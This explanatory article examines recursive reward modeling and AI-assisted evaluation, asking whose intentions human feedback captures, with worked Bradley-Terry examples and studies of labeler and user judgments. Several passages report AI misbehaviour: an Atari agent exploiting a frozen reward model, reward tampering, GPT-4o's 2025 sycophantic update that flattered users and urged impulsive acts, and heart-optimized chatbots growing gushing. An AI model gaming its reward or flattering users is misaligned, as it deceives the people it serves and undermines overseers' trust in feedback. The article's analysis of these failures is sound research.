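# User intentions as the target of recursive reward modeling and AI-assisted evaluation

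## What reward modeling is, and what the 2018 proposal meant by user intentions

Reward modeling is a way of training an AI system on tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. People judge samples of the system's behavior, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the system is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

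Recursive reward modeling extends the method to work that people struggle to judge alone, such as a long novel or a large codebase. AI systems already trained with reward modeling help a person evaluate the next, more capable system. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, set out the proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Its target is the user's intentions, meaning what the person for whom the agent acts wants it to do. But AI help changes what a person notices, and perhaps what they approve. Because each step adds more help, the process could end up serving a standard the person did not start with.

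### From comparisons to a score

People are poor at handing out numerical rewards. Leike and colleagues point out that the number a person gives for a piece of behavior often depends on how the agent has been behaving in general. So developers commonly ask for something simpler. They show a labeler (a person they pay to judge outputs) two outputs, a and b, and ask which is better. The reward model gives each output a score, r, and a formula turns the two scores into a predicted verdict:

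P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

Suppose outputs a and b are two summaries of a news article, and the reward model currently scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that the labeler will pick a 82% of the time. If the labeler picks a, the training penalty is −ln(0.82), about 0.20, and the scores change very little. If the labeler picks b, the penalty is −ln(0.18), about 1.70, and training changes the scores much more, raising r(b) and lowering r(a). Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict what labelers choose.

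Only the gap between the scores affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82%. If labelers choose output a in seven of ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The formula includes the outputs and the verdict but not how the labeler reached it, so the gap is the same whether ten people firmly disagree or one person wavers over ten sittings. It is also the same if some of the seven choices for output a were made only after reading an AI-written note about a flaw in output b.

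Reinforcement learning comes next. The agent produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Humans do not need to review every output. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, the 2018 paper's first author, wrote that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, used roughly 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human labor at about 20,000 hours and reports that people preferred the result to a pretrained model 100 times its size. A fairly small number of human judgments therefore influences a lot of the model's behavior, and anything that affects those judgments can have an equally wide effect.

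The agent can also find bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. In one Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score collapsed. This is one reason their design has the user keep giving feedback while the agent trains. The researchers could spot the failure by checking the game score, but there is no equivalent measure of what a user intends.

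*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies two strong assumptions behind RLHF: that human raters recognize good performance, and that reward models faithfully represent what raters prefer. Both could hold even if the raters' preferences changed. A reward model that faithfully represents AI-assisted verdicts might therefore not represent what the raters preferred before.

### Intentions as the definition of alignment

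Unlike board games and Atari games, tasks such as answering email or running a business do not come with a score. Leike and colleagues argue that the objective of such tasks is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. They therefore ask how to build agents whose behavior matches those intentions, and call this the agent alignment problem.

In the formal version, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action based on the history so far. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent would also get a reward at each step. Leike and colleagues replace the reward with a channel through which the user communicates intentions. A solution is a policy whose behavior accords with those intentions, so two users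 who want different things in the same environment need different policies.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* supports its ambition with a short existence proof. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, some reward function leads an optimal agent to stay within it. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. The paper calls this example trivial, and the practical worry is whether a real reward model can learn anything close to that function from a reasonable amount of feedback. The proof also assumes a single H. If a user changes her mind halfway through training about which outputs are good, H differs before and after the change, and the proof supplies a reward function for each version but no way to choose between them.

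One of the proposal's two assumptions is that machine learning can learn user intentions accurately enough. The reasons given are that most humans learn what other people want, and that machine learning has done well with other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. This seems right but incomplete. Whether a picture shows a cat doesn't depend on who helps the labeler look at it, so mistakes will cancel out as more labels are collected. A label on a novel records what one reader preferred under particular conditions, and if those conditions vary, more labels may just average over several standards.

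The other assumption is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. Leike and colleagues also give an example from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the assumption fails for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

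Leike returned to this assumption in 2022 with figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, and reports that separate review committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. On OpenAI's tasks, labelers agreed with one another 70 to 80% of the time. As counterexamples, he notes that writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and that an output built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. The NeurIPS figures are decent evidence that evaluation takes far less time than writing and gives useful information. They are weaker evidence that evaluation captures users' intentions, because two committees can agree by sharing a standard that the eventual reader does not hold.

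Leike and colleagues then narrow the problem to one agent and one user. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off different users' preferences, and when an agent should disobey, "despite their obvious importance." They claim that the method works with any ethical or legal framework as long as someone supplies enough feedback. In the 2018 setup, the same person sets the task, judges the output and is affected by the result, whereas in commercial practice a labeler judges the output and a separate end user gets the system.

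### The recursion, and the fantasy novel

Some outputs are too hard for a person to evaluate without help. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, corporate networks, the internal activations of a neural network, and a new gene introduced into an existing ecosystem, where the effects take time to appear. For such cases, they propose repeating reward modeling in steps.

In step 1, the user trains an agent, A1, with ordinary reward modeling and judges its behavior without AI help. In step 2, A1 helps the user evaluate the outputs of a second agent, A2, and the user's verdicts train A2's reward model. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent Ak. Each step is a level of the recursion. An AI system that helps the user evaluate is an evaluation assistant. A verdict given with its help is an assisted judgment, and a verdict given without it is an unassisted judgment.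 The first level is the only one that relies entirely on unassisted judgments.

The assistant might help by supplying background information, summarizing large amounts of data, interpreting the internals of the agent under evaluation, or solving a part of the problem that the user has separated out. The scheme works only if assisting evaluation is a simpler and narrower task than the one Ak is learning. Leike and colleagues expect that training all the agents together may make more sense in practice, and that the agents might even be copies of one model.

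The 2018 proposal's main example is a user who wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. To provide the reward signal directly, the user would have to read each novel in full and assess its quality, which would take a lot of time because training needs many such assessments. A second agent therefore helps with the evaluation, for example by summarizing the plot, checking spelling and grammar, summarizing how the characters develop, and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is strictly simpler than writing a novel, since it concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less text, and most educated humans could do it. The assistant also learns these tasks through reward modeling, with the user judging its summaries and checks. The user then judges the novels with the help of the assistant's work, and those judgments train the novel-writing agent.

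Suppose a user is choosing between two novels, a and b, with an assistant's notes on each. She wants a book to get lost in, and without the notes she would have forgiven a slow middle. The notes on prose flow flag the slow middle in novel a, and she picks b. The assistant may have caught something that would have bored her by page 300, or it may have led her to judge the novels on pace, which she had never much cared about. In both cases, the training data records only that she preferred b to a.

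As the levels go up, the user does less of the total work. Leike and colleagues describe her contribution as more leveraged, more abstract and possibly more coarse-grained, with automated systems filling in the details once she trusts them to. They also warn that she has to divide the evaluation exhaustively, because if no one assesses some aspect of the output, such as a novel's humor, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest another recursive remedy, in which one agent proposes a way to divide the evaluation and another points out what it omits. This would help with an aspect the user forgot, but it does not settle how much each aspect should count. A complete list can still give a novel's pace as much weight as its sense of wonder.

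*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. A separate question is whether the user's criterion itself changes, which the paper's comparison with formal logic makes easy to overlook. In that comparison, ordinary reward modeling resembles solving a formula of the form ∃x φ(x), where the agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks whether φ holds of it. One more level gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where A2 proposes x, A1 responds with a piece of assistance y, and the user evaluates x in the light of y. The quantifiers keep alternating as levels are added, and the paper argues from this that the method could reach very hard problems. The analogy fits checking a proof much better than judging a novel. In logic, φ is the same predicate at every depth, and y can only help show whether x satisfies it, but when φ stands for a person's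 evaluation, seeing y can change φ itself.

### What the definition leaves open

Leike and colleagues write that the user has only an "implicit understanding" of the task and that some intentions may have no precise formalization, which is why a model should learn them from feedback. To keep the framework flexible, they do not specify how the user communicates intentions to the agent. The user could give demonstrations, scores, comparisons or an explicit objective. This flexibility makes evaluation harder because different kinds of feedback may conflict. The same reader might show one set of priorities when she rates novels out of ten and another when she picks between two, and the definition gives no rule for deciding which answer reflects her intention.

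Throughout, Leike and colleagues treat the intention as something that already exists for the reward model to learn. They come closest to doubting this when they discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a rival formal model in which the user and the agent begin with shared beliefs about what the user might want, the user then observes her own reward function, and both act to maximize it. They object that a user who could observe her reward function could simply give it to the agent. Real users, they write, "are usually not very aware of all of their preferences", and may find it easier to communicate through choices. This is a good objection, but it only addresses people's poor access to preferences they already have. It doesn't cover the possibility that a person might have no preference about pacing until somebody brings it up.

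Two other passages come close to the subject of intentions that change during training, but the paper doesn't discuss it in these later sections or in the closing discussion. One of the alternatives it surveys trains a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, then improves that reasoning by finding and resolving inconsistencies. The standard would then change for good reasons, but the reasoning is the expert's, and the paper draws no conclusion from it about users. The other passage is about debate, a proposal in which two AI players argue in front of a human judge. It raises the question of whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. This is a worry that the judge will get the answer wrong, which presumes that there is a right answer and that persuasion doesn't change it.

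The gap matters in practice for reward tampering, the term Leike and colleagues use for an agent interfering with the process that computes its reward, including the user's feedback. They propose strengthening the integrity of the software, the hardware and the feedback. But the 2018 framework also depends on evaluation assistants influencing the user's feedback, and it gives no test for telling legitimate influence from tampering.

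Ongoing feedback doesn't show whether a change in the user's standard came from a misleading summary or from a second, closer reading. In either case, the user's new verdicts will train the reward model to match the new standard equally well.

### How the agenda developed

Leike worked on human feedback and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). On March 29, 2022, he published a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, about why AI-assisted human feedback excited him. *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of quotations, reproduces the post's central thought that people who can't evaluate what an AI system is doing don't know whether it is following their intentions. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that people who can evaluate the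 system with help do know, unless the help left their intentions unchanged.

OpenAI took up the agenda in 2022. In June it published *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, on models it had trained to describe flaws in summaries. In August it named recursive reward modeling as the basis of its main direction. One of its examples resembles the fantasy novel example, except that the model summarizes a book instead of writing one. The model also writes chapter summaries, so that the evaluator doesn't have to read the whole book. OpenAI warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. It also broadened the target slightly, by counting truthfulness, fairness and safety as "implicit intent" that its models should follow along with what an instruction asks for. Many users surely want those things, but a user who asks for a flattering reference letter may not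 want much truthfulness, and in that case the company is deciding what counts as her intent.

By December 2022, Leike was claiming less for recursive reward modeling. He wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it won't scale indefinitely and doesn't need to, as long as it scales far enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. He also wanted evaluators to be able to get back to the "ground-truth" through human judgments at each stage, so people would evaluate each assistance task separately and then use the assistance to evaluate the larger task. For the novel, this would work well on the plot summary, which someone can compare with the book, but it is less clear what ground truth there is for how much a reader ought to care about plot.

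He later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he reframed the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks. Some developers now replace or supplement human judgments with AI feedback that follows a written set of principles. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing family of reward models that write out critiques and reasoning, whereas older ones returned only a number. Critiques can also be shown to human labelers.

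Leike, writing from Anthropic, again gives the most direct recent account from inside a laboratory in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He is more optimistic than ever about alignment overall, but reports that his colleagues made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though their research on overseeing AI focused on such tasks for a good part of 2025. They don't really know why. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the techniques don't help. This is discouraging for the original example of a fantasy novel, which is about as fuzzy as a task gets, but it is one laboratory's informal account, without published numbers.

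Outsiders can't say how much of this matters for today's systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that methods that use AI to help humans evaluate complex work have "limited reliability", and adds that it is not publicly known how much they are used to train the most advanced models.

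## Deciding whose intentions the feedback represents

The 2018 proposal describes a single user, but in commercial practice that role is usually split between two people who don't know each other. An end user types a prompt, and a labeler judges the responses using written guidelines. Whether the reward model learns what the end user wanted depends on how well the labeler guesses it and how much the guidelines leave to the labeler's judgment.

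### One prompt on its way to the reward model

InstructGPT is a good example of this because its developers published much of their labeling process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample prompt that requests five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Suppose a nurse types this prompt. She is tired of night shifts but has a mortgage and can't quit, and she mentions none of this. Response a suggests a career coach, a sabbatical and retraining. She would prefer response b, which suggests asking for different hours and mentoring a newer colleague.

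The labeler sees only the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer the user's intention as best they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. A labeler might reasonably suppose that people who have lost enthusiasm want a change, and lean towards (a). That guess may be right for most people who type that sentence.

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, the researchers told labelers to favor outputs that answer the question the user meant to ask, even if she worded it badly, and that don't assume context beyond what the prompt gives. Response b assumes the nurse is staying in her job, so a careful labeler could mark it down for the assumption that makes it useful to her. In borderline cases, labelers had to ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it has labelers use their own preferences instead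 of guessing what the nurse wants.

Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. One wrong guess about the nurse can therefore bias up to 36 comparisons in the same direction, and most comparisons had only one labeler. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate for those in the remaining group. Both figures measure agreement with labelers, so even a reward model that scored 100% would still prefer response a.

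### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues adopt the 2018 definition of alignment but admit that their data may not meet it, because the labelers didn't write the prompts. They don't claim to have aligned InstructGPT with human values, or even with users in general.

The model learned most directly from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The researchers also influenced the feedback by writing the instructions, settling edge cases in a shared chat room, and choosing contractors partly for agreeing with them on a labeling test. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for much of the project those customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. A customer isn't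 always the end user. Ouyang and colleagues mention that a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

The labelers' instructions also changed without any change in the users. Labelers producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

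Some effects of the instructions were probably accidental. When a prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's reply was that there were too many factors to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, because the instructions affect the labels, which affect the reward model's scores, and the model can then learn to hedge when the user wanted a direct answer.

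Ouyang and colleagues found that a separate set of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original set. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the 40 original labelers. But the new labelers came from the same vendors and knew just as little about who had written each prompt, so their agreement doesn't help the nurse.

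### Outside judges and the person who asked

Some of the best evidence on how often she and the labeler would disagree comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor receives answers from two models whose names stay hidden until after the vote. The visitor then chooses one answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad.

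*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports a check in which experts judged a random sample of these contests again. Visitors agreed with individual experts 73 to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one match-up and 90% in the other. *VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar check for conversations about images. Excluding ties, agreement was 72% between users and experts and 77% among experts. On these figures, outsiders agree with the person who asked almost as often as they agree with each other, which is more often than the nurse's case would suggest.

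There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is probably right for many prompts, but the data would look the same if a visitor had voted for the answer that suited a purpose only she knew. Second, averages hide the prompts where the purpose matters most, because they also include prompts such as a request for the capital of Peru, where there is little to infer.

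More recent work examines what outsiders miss when a task has a hidden need behind it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer for a user simulated by another AI system. The simulated user had a full description of the need. Two human annotators, who did not see the original task, rated 990 outputs on 22 tasks from the dialogue, the final answer and the open browser tabs. Their ratings agreed more with those of an AI judge that also watched from outside than with the simulated user's, but the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successes from failures. Because the user was simulated, the result is about the value of knowing the user's need, and it seems fairly convincing on that point.

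In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators independently rated how satisfying they found 150 transcripts of agents handling tasks for simulated users. They agreed well with one another, but 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfying had failed at the task, compared with 57.3% of all conversations in the sample. Their satisfaction gave no information about whether the agent had done what the user wanted, so a developer who took their agreement as a sign of quality would have been mistaken.

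Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their texts with labels from outsiders. Human annotators and language models both had significant limitations, although the language models nearly always did better. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. A labeler guessing at a user's intent must also infer a private state from a few lines of text, although emotions differ from preferences. Hiring labelers who resemble the end users would probably help a bit.

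### Engagement as evidence of what people want

A developer might look at how people respond to answers in public instead of relying on labelers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, tested how well language models understand that response. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because raw vote counts depend on how many people see a question, they ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, then sorted them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level. They use "AI preference" to mean the qualities the models added as the target rose, not labelers' verdicts.

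A language model scored the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (how striking and memorable the wording is). When the models aimed for more engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. On the real sites, engagement was positively associated with affect and expression, and weakly negatively associated with explicit logic.

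Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor to infer engagement levels from these scores. When trained on AI answers, it ranked other AI answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.947) but did no better than guessing on real answers (−0.073). Four language models that ranked the real answers directly had average correlations between −0.127 and 0.182. These results suggest that an AI judge may be a poor substitute for a real audience.

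In the study's human evaluation, 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched real ones. They found the real answer more human in 93.3% of the pairs, but said they would rather like or endorse the AI answer in 60.4%. When the researchers used their own method to cut over-explained passages, the measured gap to real answers shrank by 54.4% on average and annotators preferred the AI answer in 67.4% of pairs, though the margins of error overlap. So in direct comparisons, annotators still favored answers that didn't fit the pattern of real votes. Zhang and colleagues caution that putting both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies.

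None of this is strong evidence of intent, because the votes come from readers, and the person who asked the question has at most one of them. The top answer to the nurse's question might be a funny story about quitting to keep bees, which thousands of people enjoyed but she can't use. Engagement can show what appeals to an audience, and it can reveal when a model predicts that appeal poorly. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as platform signals, not as a direct measure of preference, and their findings as associations.

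### Asking the end users

The obvious remedy is to use feedback from the people the system is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, because expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a response with a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

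The reward model predicted behavior very well. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta observed in live tests. When the researchers trained on the reward model, the version that weighted hearts moderately received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version that weighted them heavily received 28% more.

Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Models trained on hearts became more positive and bubbly, and optimizing too strongly for hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely give them hearts, and helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased. Han and colleagues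 chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, but they don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction. People can return to a chatbot for many reasons besides getting what they intended.

OpenAI had a more public version of the problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely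 amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses.

Before launch, some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, though none tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch enforced that. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

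OpenAI made several changes at once, including to memory, and called its assessment an early one, so this wasn't a clean experiment on user ratings. Still, end users were rating their own conversations, so nobody had to guess at their purposes, and their approval helped move the model in a direction that OpenAI decided was bad for them. Somebody other than the raters had to make that judgment. OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. That is reasonable, but it means the company's judgment again affects how user feedback becomes reward.

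A user's follow-up message carries more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that asking users for feedback can be disruptive, so they studied what people type after a model's response, such as a request for clarification. Using the content of these messages improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

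Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) are more optimistic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had two models revise responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it.

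Before the experiment, though, they removed complaints that applied only to the person complaining. Their example is someone who requests a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. An AI filter judged only 47.9% of complaints relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The filter makes sense for training a general model. But if the target is what this user intends, it would discard much of the best evidence, including complaints like "I can't leave my job."

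### Choosing among the sources

Both remaining options involve the prompt's author earlier. One is to have people judge responses to their own prompts. Arena collects such judgments as votes, in exchange for free access to models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes how these votes can be unreliable: some voters don't care, some want to push a favorite model up the rankings, and some choose arbitrarily between answers they can hardly tell apart.

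Paying people should help with the first problem. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries judged responses by their own opinions, first on set prompts and then on prompts they wrote. The data vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on country and education. Annotators who judge by their own opinions don't have to guess somebody else's intent, but those who make up a question because the job requires one may not need the answer.

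The other option is for users to write down what they want in more detail. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues for this with the example of an excellent essay on molecular genetics that would get top marks from a standard evaluator but be useless to someone who wanted to apply the ideas to IT systems. The paper reports that structured prompts produce responses that better fit the user's goal. However, the researchers devised the measure themselves, and a judge still has to infer the goal from what the user wrote, so the evidence is a little circular.

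| Source of feedback | Cost | Expertise | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers guess at intent | Wages for every verdict | Developers can hire and train for it | Guidelines or the labeler's own taste fill the gaps in the prompt |
| Prompt authors judge | Free access to models, or wages | They know their purpose but may miss factual errors | Careless votes, and prompts with no need behind them |
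| End users rate responses | Almost nothing per rating, but few people bother | The same as for prompt authors | Agreeable or warm responses win |
| End users follow up | Cheap to collect, harder to interpret | They can name the exact problem | Users who give up leave no message, and filters drop personal requests |
| Users or developers write specifications | Time before the task starts | Depends on the writer | Wants that the writer didn't think to mention |

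Developers can combine rows. They could reasonably have prompt authors decide which response serves their purpose and have labelers with the right expertise check the facts, since each group is strong where the other is weak. This would cost more than ratings alone, and the developer would still have to decide what to do when the author prefers the response with the error in it. At the least, developers should record who gave each verdict and what that person could see, because otherwise the reward model's training data won't distinguish a labeler's guess from the nurse's own choice.

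### What an evaluation assistant picks up from labelers

The choice of source matters even more when a developer uses the same feedback to build an evaluation assistant. Suppose labelers write critiques of career advice, and the developer trains an assistant to imitate them. The labelers criticize what they can see, such as an unsupported claim, a rambling list, or an overconfident tone. They rarely write that a response ignores the user's mortgage, because they don't know she has one. The assistant therefore learns to comment on evidence and length, but rarely on the user's circumstances.

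Now the developer lets the nurse judge for herself, with the assistant's notes next to each response. The assistant criticizes response b for citing no evidence for mentoring and for assuming she wants to keep her job, but it raises no objections to response a. She may ignore the notes, or they may lead her to decide that a is the more serious answer and pick it. The data would then show an end user's judgment, even though the labelers' priorities had determined what she looked at. If an agent trained on such judgments assists at the next level, it will tend to apply the same priorities.

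This is an inference from how the training works, and the strength of the effect is an open question. The closest evidence is from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who also tested whether an AI judge could recognize which revision fixed the problem a user had complained about. The judge saw the prompt and two revisions, only one of which had solved the problem, but it did not see the complaint. On real conversations, it chose the right revision in 34% of cases when the larger model had written the revisions and in 54% when the smaller one had. These figures are uncertain because the automated check of whether a problem was solved agreed poorly with a human annotator on the real conversations.

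The check was much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted, where the judge was right in 54.6% and 80.9% of cases. In a further test, the larger model judged the smaller model's revisions. It was right 87.7% of the time about errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time about errors it could fix only with the user's complaint. An evaluation assistant may therefore be least reliable on the things it needs a user to tell it.

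A developer can check for this with fairly little effort by asking some end users to critique responses to their own prompts, then comparing how often the users and the assistant raise each kind of complaint. If the users often write that they can't leave their jobs while the assistant often asks for citations, the assistant's critiques still reflect the labelers' intentions.

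## Measuring how stable unassisted judgments are

Suppose the nurse picks response b on Monday. On Thursday she sees the same two responses with an assistant's notes beside them and picks response a. The notes may have changed her mind, but she might also have picked a without them. A developer can't attribute the change to the assistant before finding out how much verdicts vary when people judge alone. Those verdicts vary from day to day, from person to person, and with the setting in which people see the responses.

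### Asking the same person twice

Retest agreement is how often a labeler gives the same verdict when shown the same item again. To measure it, a developer repeats some items after a delay, hides the earlier answers, and ideally swaps the positions of the two responses being compared. Without the swap, a labeler who always picks the response on the left would look perfectly consistent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of the kind of judgment used to train reward models. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Ten participants repeated 75 judgments three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first rated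 an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had rated it slightly better.

These people failed to repeat about a third of their verdicts, even though they were judging answers to their own questions. But with only 75 judgments, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way even if every judgment were independent. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance.

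The researchers then built and tested their reward model using only the strong preferences, which makes sense if the aim is a clean training signal. Excluding slight preferences would be a mistake when measuring an assistant's influence, because they are probably the ones an assistant can change most easily.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger retest on a different kind of choice. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the feature order and patient positions shuffled.

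For each of the six comparisons, the researchers identified the patient each person chose most often and counted how often that person chose the other one. On average, this happened about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less steady when the features were evenly split. This is much better evidence than ten people rejudging chatbot answers, but people may take more care when deciding who gets a kidney than when comparing two paragraphs, so the figures could be too low for ordinary labeling.

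*InterSocialBench* (2026) found less stable judgments among participants choosing what a companion robot should do in various situations. Each participant saw one situation twice, and their top choices matched in 43 cases and differed in 56. The researchers caution that a single repeat per person can't distinguish inattention from a real change of preference.

Existing datasets sometimes contain accidental retests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports some in PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people scored chatbot responses to their own prompts on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

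Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the person had no real preference about the greeting, which is plausible. But PRISM participants rated up to four responses to a prompt together, so the greeting's rating may have depended on how good the other replies were. A proper retest has to show the person everything that was on the screen the first time.

### How much change chance can explain

Suppose the nurse has a settled preference on each of 100 pairs. Each time she judges a pair, there is a probability p that she gives the opposite verdict because of a slip, a distraction or a passing mood. Her two verdicts on a pair differ if exactly one of them flips. Either the first flips and the second doesn't, or the reverse, so:

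P(verdicts differ) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If an evaluator repeats her verdict 80% of the time, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.2, where p is the chance that she departs from her settled verdict in a given session. This makes p about 0.11, so she changes about 20 verdicts in 100 between sessions even though she gives her settled verdict 89% of the time. If a developer adds an assistant to the second session and 20 verdicts in 100 change, chance can explain all of the changes. The assistant may still have had an effect, for example by preventing some slips and causing about as many new changes. A group that judges twice without the assistant would show how many changes to expect by chance.

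The formula gives p = 0.2 for the 68% retest agreement on chatbot answers. Keswani and colleagues counted departures from a person's usual answer, so their 6 to 20% is already a rough estimate of p. At those rates, about 11 to 32% of verdicts would differ between any two showings, so their least stable comparisons are about as unstable as the verdicts on chatbot answers.

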